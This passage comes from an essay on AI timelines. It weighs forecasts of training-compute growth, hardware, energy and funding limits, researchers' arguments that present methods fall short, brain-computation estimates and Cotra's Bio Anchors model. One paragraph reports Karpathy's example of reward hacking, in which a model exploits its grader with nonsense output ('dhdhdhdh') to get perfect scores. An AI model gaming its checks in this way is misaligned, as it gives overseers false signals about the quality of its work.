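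Nesov's later estimates suggest that Suleyman's forecast is possible but roughly a year early. A run 58 times as large as Nesov's figure for 2026 would take about 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is close to what he expected for 2029.

Suleyman's essay also cites a forecast that the world's computing power for AI will reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2027, a tenfold increase in three years, or about 2.2 times a year. If the largest training runs grow much faster, at 5 times a year, they must use a rapidly growing share of the world's chips or last much longer. By the end of 2028 they would need about ten times their present share. A run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP would occupy more than a fifth of 100 million H100s for 100 days, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit numbers. One company would have to control all the chips used in the run, or newer ones of equal power, while still serving its customers.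 This requirement is the weakest part of the forecast for training runs, and their growth of 5 times a year can't continue long after 2028 unless the world's supply of chips grows much faster.

Nobody will be able to say exactly whether the forecast came true, because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. To make up the thousandfold increase, physical compute would have to grow only eightfold if algorithms improve by a factor of 6 a year, but 130-fold if they improve by a factor of 2.1.

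Two weeks after the essay, Suleyman wrote on X that the world was looking at "1000x the existing 1,000,000,000,000x". The two figures aren't comparable, because the trillionfold growth since 2010 is in physical compute, whereas the thousandfold growth to come includes better algorithms. Future growth in physical compute alone is closer to 60x.

### What could stop the number of chips from growing

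Epoch AI argued, with figures from mid-2025, that the growth of compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer. Nobody knows how much money a model with a thousand times the compute would earn, so investors prefer to pay for one increase and see what the resulting product earns before deciding on the next. The wait between increases grows as companies move from renting chips to constructing buildings, power plants and chip factories.

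| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about half a year |
| about $3 billion | building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| about $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years |
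| about $300 billion | building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On these estimates, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. On that trend alone, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030, but longer lead times move the date to about 2035. Epoch AI gets this five-year delay by assuming that the delays accumulate. Adding only a single year for each tenfold increase would postpone the date by about two years.

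Lead times can also shrink. xAI built Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Companies can build large sites in phases and apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI conceded that the effect might be half as large as it estimated. It also expected training compute to keep growing 5 times a year for another year or two even if total investment slowed, because companies could move chips from other uses to training. Once a company has done that, its training runs can grow only as fast as its stock of chips, unless it lets them run longer.

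Epoch AI's figures for chip sales and performance per dollar, given earlier, imply that spending on chips was still growing about 1.7 times a year in late 2026. That is slower than the 2.35 times a year by which Nesov estimated the cost of the largest training systems had been growing. The cost of the largest systems can grow faster than spending in the rest of the industry for a while, but not indefinitely.

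The prices customers were paying to renew leases on old chips suggested that buyers still wanted more than the factories could supply. Memory was especially scarce. Suleyman writes that AI's demand for it has caused a worldwide shortage and raised the cost of new smartphones. Such a shortage reduces the amount of hardware even when investors are willing to pay, because a fixed budget buys fewer chips as memory takes up more of their cost.

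He regards energy as the main constraint, but he considers it plausible that by 2030 the industry will be adding 200 gigawatts of computing capacity every year. A GB200 rack draws 120 kilowatts, about as much as 100 homes, so 200 gigawatts would power about 1.7 million racks. At Nesov's price of $4 million per rack, they would cost almost $7 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief in 2024 when Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in total, not per year, for chips and data centres. Racks will change by 2030, but adding 200 gigawatts a year looks far less plausible than the thousandfold gain.

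Suleyman responds to the energy problem by saying that solar power has become almost 100 times cheaper in fifty years and that battery prices have fallen 97% in thirty. But in the next few years, construction time will probably be a bigger obstacle than the price of electricity. Epoch AI reports that the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and that Meta's Hyperion site, with more than 1.5 gigawatts, was due in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after Meta planned it. Adding 200 gigawatts a year would mean completing more than a hundred sites of that size annually.

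Local opposition can slow construction too. In June 2026, Nilay Patel of The Verge told Suleyman that some places had banned data centres. Suleyman pointed to Microsoft's promise to protect nearby residents from higher electricity bills. That promise might make new sites more welcome, but it doesn't make them quicker to build.

These limits all make better chips more important. If a company's budget stops growing, it can still get 1.4 to 1.5 times as much compute each year from better price-performance. If it can't get more electricity, better energy efficiency still lets compute grow about 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. If factories can't make more chips, each chip can still get faster, and one reader of Nesov's essay put the gain in speed for a given area of silicon at 1.35 times a year. Whichever limit comes first, growth falls from about 3.5 times a year to roughly the rate at which chips improve.

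### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov expected money to run out first. If spending on the largest training system keeps growing by a factor of 2.35 a year, the system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He called the 2028 figure borderline plausible but thought the 2030 figure "probably can't actually happen" unless AI had become far more capable by then.

Nesov based this on what AI could earn. Today's technology giants show that a product mildly useful to everybody brings in something like $100 billion a year. A company with that income could perhaps afford a $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings and power. If AI could do a substantial part of all paid work, the market would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, and a system costing $770 billion might make sense. One reader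 wanted a forecast of the revenue needed for each level of investment, so that people could check whether companies were on course. Nesov didn't offer one, so the date of the slowdown he predicts is hard to test in advance.

He calculates that the largest training systems become about 2,000 times as fast from 2022 to 2028. If spending then stays level, growth comes only from price-performance, which improves by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase takes 22 years, until 2050. The same method gives the time needed for a thousandfold increase in physical compute at other growth rates.

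| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| trend in the largest training runs since 2020 | 5 times | 4.3 |
| Nesov's training systems, 2022 to 2026 | 3.55 times | 5.5 |
| AI chips sold each quarter, late 2026 | 2.5 times | 7.5 |
| spending grows about 10% a year | 1.55 times | 16 |
| spending stays level | 1.4 times | 20.5 |

If spending stays constant, a new chip family every 23 months provides about 1.9 times as much compute. Between 2022 and 2026, the industry's compute grew by that factor every six months. Suleyman's five generations would increase compute about 25-fold in almost ten years with constant spending, but the same increase would take two and a half years at the 2022–2026 pace. A forecast expressed in chip generations therefore means little unless it also includes how fast spending will grow.

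The second 2,000-fold increase might also help less than the first. Nesov calculated that a mixture-of-experts model using one parameter in 32 would ideally train on about 240 tokens per active parameter. A training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would then need about 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10^28 about 1,400 trillion. Developers' largest disclosed training sets in 2025 held about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little harm, but to reach 1,400 trillion they would have to repeat a set of 100 trillion 14 times, which Nesov doubted would work well. One reader suspected that such large sets already express the same ideas many times in different words, which would make repetition even less useful. Another pointed out that a larger set still gives a model more examples of rare things, including some that appear once in a hundred billion tokens.

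Several readers thought the slowdown Nesov projected was too severe. Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, and one reader expected competition to remove most of this margin, which would cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60%. There is some evidence that this has begun, since Suleyman claims that Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip is 30% cheaper than a GB200 in the company's clusters. But this would be a one-time price cut, and Nesov replied that it would save less than three of the 22 years, and that if prices fell quickly, even more of the total growth would come before 2030.

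Another reader started from the supply of chips instead of money. He multiplied the yearly growth in chip performance (1.35 times), in the production of AI chips (1.65) and in the share of them used in one training run (1.5), and got about 3.4 times a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. The share can't rise forever, and production can grow quickly only for a while. AI chips used just 5 to 10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so they could displace other products until further growth required new factories. After that, he expected growth of about 1.3 times a year from production and 1.2 from performance, or 1.56 combined.

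Nesov then reconsidered his assumption that spending would stay level. The largest investment projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each invest about $80 billion a year. If AI companies grow at a similar pace, a training system could cost about $840 billion by 2050, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. He and the reader agreed on growth of roughly 1.55 times a year after 2028. This estimate is better supported than the original 1.4 because they used different methods, but it is still less than half the earlier pace.

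The slowdown could also be worse than either of them assumed. A third reader pointed out that chip sales fund much of the research behind new designs. If spending on AI chips stops growing, so will the money for new generations, and each improvement tends to need more research than the last. Nesov answered that chip research takes many years to reach the market, so research funded during the boom of the 2020s might still improve chips in the 2030s. He agreed that the slowdown would be deeper if price-performance stalled. This exchange makes it harder to treat quantity and generations as alternatives, because today's large chip purchases help pay for the next decade's better chips.

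His later estimates still include the slowdown but change its timing. In 2025 he already thought that the largest systems he had forecast for 2028 might not appear until 2029 to 2031. In the 2026 figures, training compute grows by a factor of about 4 a year until 2029 and then about 1.7 a year until 2031.

### Why AGI may be likelier before 2030 than just after

If compute grows quickly until about 2029 and slowly afterwards, AGI is more likely to arrive in any given year before the slowdown than in any given year soon after it. Suppose nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, and the amount is equally likely to fall within each order of magnitude. The chance that AGI arrives in a particular year is then proportional to the number of orders of magnitude by which compute grows that year. Growth of 3.55 times a year is 0.55 orders of magnitude, and growth of 1.4 times is 0.15. If each order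 of magnitude has a 10% chance of including the amount needed (an invented figure), the yearly chance of AGI falls from 5.5% to 1.5%.

Nesov similarly thought that if the compute available around 2030, together with easy improvements in how people use the models, doesn't bring AI to the crucial level, the remaining progress "might take a while", possibly decades. He added in the discussion that he didn't particularly expect this outcome but couldn't confidently rule it out.

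The argument is about relative chances, so someone can accept it and still think AGI by 2030 is unlikely. The size of the drop in the yearly chance also depends on software. If better algorithms keep multiplying effective compute by 2.8 a year, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year before the slowdown and 0.6 orders of magnitude a year afterwards. The yearly chance in the example then falls only from 10% to 6%. The drop would be larger if a shortage of chips for experiments also slowed algorithmic progress.

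One of Nesov's readers expected slower growth in compute to affect algorithmic progress only after a delay, because companies need time to learn how to run much larger training jobs and researchers would keep finding improvements for a while with the chips they already had. He guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding chips and staff altogether, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. This seems reasonable, and on this argument it would extend the most likely years for AGI into the early 2030s.

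If investors stopped increasing their spending, it would probably be because AI had disappointed them, which would be evidence that AGI was further away than they had thought. If AI were earning enough to justify larger systems, they would keep increasing their spending, and growth would depend on factories and power plants instead. The comparison between the years before and after 2030 therefore applies mainly if AI is useful but not yet transformative.

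The argument also assumes that enough compute will produce AGI. If the field still needs the "couple more big breakthroughs" that Suleyman described to The Verge, their timing may have little to do with the size of the largest cluster, and the years after 2030 could be as promising as the years before.

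## The view that present methods fall short on any hardware

Several well-known researchers think AGI requires at least one new idea, which buying more chips would not supply. They disagree about which ability current methods lack.

Yann LeCun, who questioned in February 2026 whether current architectures can reach AGI at all, thinks they lack a model of the physical world. Language models learn mainly from text, and people write down very little of what a small child learns by looking at things and dropping them. More compute helps developers get more out of the text, but it can't supply information that was never written down. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, including the effects of their own actions. Developers already train models on images and video, so his case also depends on the claim that predicting words and pixels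 is a poor way to learn from such material.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, is more concerned with reliability. He argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. A bigger model trained on more examples makes fewer mistakes, but its users still can't predict where they will occur. Marcus would combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. Today's AI agents are already hybrids to some extent, because they write and run ordinary code, so it is hard to say whether their progress counts for or against his view.

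### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks the basic problem is generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first, only more so.

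People might learn quickly because evolution has prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, so he gives limited weight to LeCun's observation that a young person can learn to drive in ten hours. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Since people learn those quickly too, he concludes they have a better way of learning.

Some researchers reply that a teenager learning to drive has already spent almost two decades learning about the world, so ten hours is the wrong number to compare with a model's training. They also cite experiments in which people lose much of their advantage on tasks where their prior knowledge is useless. These points weaken the driving example more than they weaken Sutskever's overall comparison, because a 15-year-old has still seen only a tiny fraction of the text in a model's training data.

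Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he says developers could get the same results without them, only more slowly. A value function estimates partway through a task whether it is going well, so that a model can learn before it reaches the end. Sutskever thinks poor generalisation is a more fundamental problem, and that the idea needed to fix it is still missing. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and he doubts that 100 times the scale would transform what AI can do.

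At constant spending, Suleyman's five chip generations would increase training compute only about 25-fold. If Sutskever is right, AGI might not arrive even after all five.

He expects a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, to arrive in 5 to 20 years, between late 2030 and late 2045. He describes the system as something like a gifted 15-year-old. It would not know every job in advance, but it could learn any of them.

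### Learning on the job

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy*), Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding members, gave a longer list of deficits. He judged AI agents by whether a company would use one in place of an employee or intern, and said it would take about a decade to make them good enough. (Fortune (2025) reported this as "at least a decade".) He based the estimate on 15 years of watching predictions in the field, and said it "just feels like a decade to me".

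Continual learning was high on Karpathy's list of abilities that models lack. A model begins every conversation from the same state. It can use what is in the conversation but doesn't store any of it in its parameters, whereas people seem to store some of what they experience when they sleep. Patel suggested that this ability might appear by itself if developers rewarded models for remembering across many sessions. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because the model would still start from scratch each time.

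Karpathy also explained why more training of the current kind might not help. In reinforcement learning, a model makes perhaps a hundred attempts at a problem. If three reach the right answer, training reinforces every step in those three, including the mistaken ones. An attempt may take minutes of computation but show only whether the final answer was right, which he called "sucking supervision through a straw".

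Developers could have another model grade each step, but the model in training learns to exploit the grader. In one case he described, a model's scores suddenly became perfect because its answers had turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string the grader rated as correct. He thought such a grader might be usable for 10 or 20 rounds of training but not for 100 or 1,000, in which case spending extra compute on further rounds makes the result worse.

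Models can't easily write their own training material either. Karpathy said that a model asked ten times to reflect on a book chapter gives nearly the same answer each time, and that a model trained too long on such text gets worse. He considered all these problems solvable and expected three to five more major changes in training methods.

### What a new method would need from hardware

None of this shows whether today's chips are good enough. A better method could need far less hardware than current ones. In the same interview, Patel calculated that a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text, but uses 320 kilobytes of KV cache for each token in a conversation. At that rate, an agent that kept 100 million tokens of work experience in its cache would need 32 TB, more than the memory of a Rubin rack. Newer models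 use less memory per token, but the cache still grows with experience. Karpathy suggested storing what each user's model has learned in a small set of extra parameters, which would take very little space.

Karpathy also thinks much of a model's size goes into memorising a training set that is mostly rubbish. He would like to strip out the facts and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look things up. He guessed that in 20 years a good core might have a billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would take up 1 GB, and a single H100 could hold dozens of copies. Patel thought even a billion was surprisingly high, since a model with 20 billion parameters had already overtaken the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion. But Karpathy expected developers to distil the small model from a much better one, so they might still need a huge cluster to produce it.

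His experiment suggests that ideas and hardware have to improve together. He rebuilt a neural network that LeCun designed in 1989 to read handwritten digits, then added algorithmic improvements from the next 33 years, which halved the error. To reduce it further, he needed ten times as much data and much longer training.

Other ideas might make hardware more important. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, gwern hypothesises that human brains learn well because they are extremely large networks for the amount they learn, trained in an unusually noisy way. Such a network would perform badly until late in training and then generalise very well. The proposal is meant to save both data and compute, but a network with far more parameters would also need far more memory. LeCun's approach could also require a lot of hardware, because video contains much more data than text. Sutskever admits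 that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case matching them "might be more difficult".

Sutskever is more confident that the research itself doesn't need the largest clusters. No experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he compares to about two GPUs from 2025. Patel objected that researchers adopted the Transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and asked how SSI would recognise the next one. He also cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised. Sutskever answered that larger companies divide their compute among many projects and that SSI has enough to prove its ideas. He has an obvious interest in believing this. He agrees that more compute helps in building the best possible system, so a small company could discover the method and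 still need a large cluster to get the most out of it.

### Byrnes's argument about modest hardware

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet, and that the human brain proves such a thing can exist. He expects its discovery to lead suddenly to AI that is far more powerful than language models and uses compute far more efficiently. He thinks that once an early version does anything impressive, researchers might need no more than about 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. New chip generations would then hardly matter, because the world would already have much more hardware than the new method required.

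Byrnes argues that modest hardware should be enough because a brain-like algorithm shouldn't need more computation than a brain. Another of his essays, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, treats the brain's computation as an upper bound for a human-level system. It also discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that such a system would need ridiculously little compute, and a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that is orders of magnitude above Byrnes's estimate.

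An upper bound of this kind applies to a well-designed program, but the first human-level system may be poorly designed. It might barely work on the world's largest cluster and become efficient years later. The arrival date depends on the hardware that the inefficient first version needs.

GPUs may also be bad at imitating a brain. Neurons have many connections, some over long distances, so a program with the same structure might spend most of its time moving data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. One of Byrnes's critics suggested that matching the brain's data traffic would take about 5,000 GPUs. The critic got that number from a chatbot, so it is weak evidence, but counting only arithmetic could still make the task look too easy.

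Timing is the weakest part of Byrnes's argument. He makes it plausible that human-level AI could eventually run on today's chips, but he gives much less reason to expect it soon. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm, and a simple idea can take decades to discover. The best reply is that experiments at the right scale have only recently become cheap. On one rough estimate, a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP and would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. The illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips from the start of this account would finish it in about two hours. But evolution shaped the newborn brain, and researchers may have to repeat some of evolution's search. The person who made the cost estimate gave AGI only about a 20% chance within a decade if progress with current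 methods stalled.

### Abilities that arrived anyway

People who expect scaling to continue can point to abilities that arrived sooner than critics such as Karpathy expected. In October 2025 he said that agents "just don't work". He later concluded that they had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. In an example from that article, an agent took 30 minutes to build a video analysis dashboard that would have taken him a weekend three months before. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic's pre-training team, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). By October he was saying that the most advanced systems could do in weeks what had taken experts years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

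In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer geohot (2026) says he had also expected current methods to level off, because mediocre training data would produce mediocre models. He now calls that reasoning "dumb", since new models write some kinds of code better than he does. Still, he thinks the small amount of data the brain learns from shows how much more efficient AI could become, and he worries about what much better software could do on current hardware. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) notes that many others changed their views as suddenly as Karpathy did. Opinions that change this fast are not a very reliable guide in either direction.

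These reversals are strong evidence against the claim that useful agents were a decade away. They are weaker evidence about the missing abilities, because most of the examples come from programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. In early 2026 Karpathy wrote that agents still needed human judgement, taste and oversight, and he doesn't seem to have published a new date for AGI.

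Critics reply that benchmarks don't measure what is missing. Sutskever suspects that companies, without quite meaning to, design training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. That would explain how a model could do well on hard tests yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first. According to The Decoder (2025), he also clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements while "something important" remained missing. Better scores therefore don't refute him, but his claim is hard to test because it allows for almost any amount of progress.

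Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, agrees that inefficient use of data is a real limitation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), he says he expects it to "melt away" once AI systems do all AI research, a stage he thinks slightly more likely than not to arrive in 2027. On his view, scaling only has to produce a system that can invent human-like learning. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind doubts that AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could set off such rapid progress, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

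### Observations that would decide it

A fair test of learning would be to give an AI system an unfamiliar job and the same instruction a new employee gets. Patel guessed that people hired by SSI become productive within about six months. If a system improved as quickly as those employees at work its developers had never trained it for, and kept what it learned, that would count strongly against Sutskever's and Karpathy's 2025 descriptions of current methods. If successive models did better on standard tests but needed just as many examples to learn a new job, the critics would have the better case.

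Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both achievements would be relevant to the view that present methods fall short, the second especially to LeCun's version of it, but what they showed would depend on how much practice the systems needed. A system would show what Sutskever says is missing if it mastered a newly released game in a few hours rather than after a million attempts. The relevant measure for Marcus is how often a system fails on unusual cases, rather than its average score.

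If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, it will reach 100 times its late-2025 level by about the autumn of 2028, and Sutskever's remark about scale can be tested then. If models still learn much less efficiently than people at that point, that would support him. Revenue would not show whether he is right, because he expects companies to earn enormous sums even if their methods stall.

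Both sides could claim the same success. Sutskever concedes that it is unclear whether to call a new training method scaling or a better use of resources, and companies keep many of their methods secret. The label doesn't affect whether AGI depends on new chips. If the first system that learns like a person needs a few hundred H100s, hardware was good enough years earlier and the missing idea was the obstacle. If the same idea fails on clusters of GB200s but works on Rubin or Feynman, both the idea and newer chips were needed.

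## How much computation human-level AI would need

Any method of producing human-level AI will require enough hardware to train and run it. The human brain is the only system known to have human-level intelligence, so most estimates of the computation required start with how much a brain performs.

### The brain in operations per second

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated how many operations a second a program would need to match the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, then scaled the number up to the size of the brain. Scientists understand the retina's processing better than that of any other part of the nervous system, and much of its work is detecting edges and movement, which computer programs can also do. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec arrived at 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain. By the late 1990s he preferred about 10^14, because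 he thought a retina did the work of a billion (10^9) computer instructions a second and the brain was about 100,000 times as large.

In his book, Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations a second around 2010, and AI to match people at about the same time. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. Moravec's hardware forecast was only two years off, but human-level AI didn't follow, because nobody knew what program to run on the machines.

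*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the most thorough estimate. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

One method is to count the signals passing between neurons in the brain. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s in total.

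Another method generalises Moravec's. It takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, such as the retina or part of the visual system, and scales up the program's computing requirements to the whole brain.

The limit method uses physics to find a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can't erase more bits per second than

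20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

This gives a ceiling on FLOP/s only if we assume that every useful operation erases at least one bit. Carlsmith addresses that step separately, with arguments based on algorithms and on hardware.

The fourth method estimates how much information the parts of a brain can send one another, then how much arithmetic a computer with the same capacity for communication could normally do. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* records Carlsmith's conversations with Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, about this method and Landauer's principle.

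Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do tasks as well as the human brain, and he thought it unlikely that more than 10^21 would be needed. Both estimates assume the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

His main range of 10^13 to 10^17 spans a factor of 10,000. At the pace set from the A100 to the GB200, 16-bit speed would take eight to ten chip families, or 15 to 19 years, to rise that much. The uncertainty about the brain is therefore wider than Suleyman's range of two to five generations.

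### Comparing a brain with a chip

One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. His range runs from the equivalent of a hundredth of an H100 to 100 H100s. A single GB200 rack has a theoretical speed of 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it could run about 70 brains at the central estimate, or slightly less than one at the high end. If arithmetic were all that mattered, the hardware that Suleyman ruled out could probably run a human-level system.

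Memory makes the comparison much less favourable. If a program has to store one byte for each synapse, it needs 100 to 1,000 TB. One H100 can do the arithmetic but has only 80 GB of memory, so the program would need at least 1,250 of them, or seven GB200 racks. Storing 1,000 TB would take 12,500 H100s or about 70 racks.

A synapse also stores its strength where it acts on a signal, whereas a chip has to fetch each stored number from memory before using it. This may still be fast enough, because an H100 can read its whole memory about 40 times a second, while an average neuron fires once a second or less. But the chips would also have to exchange signals with each other, which could slow them down.

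A cluster of 1,250 H100s running one such program would use less than 0.1% of its arithmetic capacity. Its owner could use more by running many copies that share one set of parameters, as companies already do when they serve many users with one language model. A program with as many parameters as the brain has synapses might then be far too expensive for one user but affordable for a thousand sharing it.

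Yudkowsky gives several reasons to think a good program would need less computation than a brain. Even a fast neuron can usually fire only about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that the brain recognises things in at most about 100 consecutive steps. The brain makes up for this slowness by doing an enormous number of things at once. A computer that takes a billion steps a second can imitate a thousand slow processes by running them in turn, but a thousand slow processors generally can't do the same for a fast process. Neurons are also noisy, so the brain may use many synapses for a calculation that a few transistors do exactly.

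These are good reasons to treat the brain as inefficient. But like Byrnes's upper bound, they apply to a well-designed program, not necessarily to the first one that works.

### A lifetime of learning

The estimates so far concern a finished system. To estimate training compute in the same way, one can count the operations a brain performs while its owner grows up and learns. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Carlsmith's central estimate the total is

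10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

His range of brain speeds gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. (The lower estimate of 3 × 10^23 mentioned earlier corresponds to about ten years of learning.)

AI companies have already trained models with far more computation than this. GPT-4's training in 2022 used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 lifetimes at the central figure. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP, which is above the top of the range. Its successor, Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or around 500 lifetimes.

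If a human lifetime's worth of computation were enough, human-level AI should have existed by 2025 at the latest. By the end of 2026 some people, including Jensen Huang, said it existed, but many others disagreed. Evidently, either today's training methods are less efficient than a child's learning, or the comparison leaves something out.

The lifetime estimate leaves out evolution's contribution, and it may underestimate how much computation neurons do. If a brain performed 10^21 operations a second, the highest rate Carlsmith considered at all likely, a lifetime would total 10^30 FLOP, and no company has come near that.

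Models and people also differ greatly in how much computation they use relative to the amount of language they take in, which the totals don't show. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP for each token of text. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 30 years. At the central estimate, that is 4.6 × 10^15 FLOP per word, or almost 2,000 times as much. This overstates the computation people use for language, because they also use their brains for seeing, moving and other things. The gap still fits gwern's idea that brains are unusually large networks for the amount they learn.

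Passing the lifetime mark is therefore evidence against using it to predict a date, but not against the claim that present hardware is good enough. If Carlsmith's estimates are about right, anyone who could give a machine what evolution built into the human brain, and then train it as efficiently as a child learns, would have had enough chips years ago.

### Cotra's model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, turned comparisons of this kind into a forecast of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, became the standard reference for compute-based forecasts.

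According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra estimated how much computation the brain performs, then how much would be needed to train a neural network of similar power with 2020 methods. She assumed the training requirement would fall over time as algorithms improved, and asked when somebody could afford it.

Since nobody knew the requirement, she used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight. Most of the weight went to a neural network about as large as a brain. By Yudkowsky's account, the central version had 3 × 10^14 parameters, used 10^16 operations for each second of activity and needed 10^13 rounds of training. (Cotra allowed for artificial networks being less efficient than brains, which is why the speed is ten times Carlsmith's.) The total also depends on the "horizon", which is how long the model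 has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it:

training compute = 10^16 × 10^13 × horizon in seconds

A model that gets useful feedback every second would need 10^29 FLOP. One that has to work for a year before anyone can judge the result would need 30 million times as much.

The table shows Cotra's weights. Each requirement is the rough centre of a wide range, and the requirements for brain-sized networks come from the formula above.

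| Anchor | Rough requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| computation in a human lifetime | 10^24 or somewhat more | 5% |
| brain-sized network, horizon of about 30 seconds | 3 × 10^30 | 20% |
| brain-sized network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^33 | 30% |
| brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | 3 × 10^36 | 15% |
| network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
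| computation in all of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| none of these is enough | | 10% |

The genome anchor treats our genes as the equivalent of a program's parameters. A genome holds less than a gigabyte, so the network is small, but the effects of a genetic change on survival and reproduction took years to appear, so the horizon is long.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra counted the operations performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Most of those animals were about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might perform 10^4 operations a second. About 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, so the total over nearly a billion years (10^16 seconds or a little more) is about 10^41 operations. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 follow-up, gives 10^45, which seems to be an error.

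To get a date, Cotra combined the requirement with three trends. In her model, an AI project can afford to train the system once

dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms since 2020 ≥ requirement with 2020 methods

She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and the cost to double every two years after that, until it reached about 1% of the American economy. She also expected the FLOP a dollar buys to double every two and a half years, and the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years.

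In 2040, for example, the largest training run would cost about $180 billion. A dollar bought roughly 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and would buy 2.6 × 10^19 by 2040, so the run would use about 5 × 10^30 FLOP of physical compute. Better algorithms would multiply this by about 250, giving 10^33 FLOP of effective compute. A company could then easily afford to train a brain-sized network with a horizon of 30 seconds, but not quite one with a horizon of nine hours.

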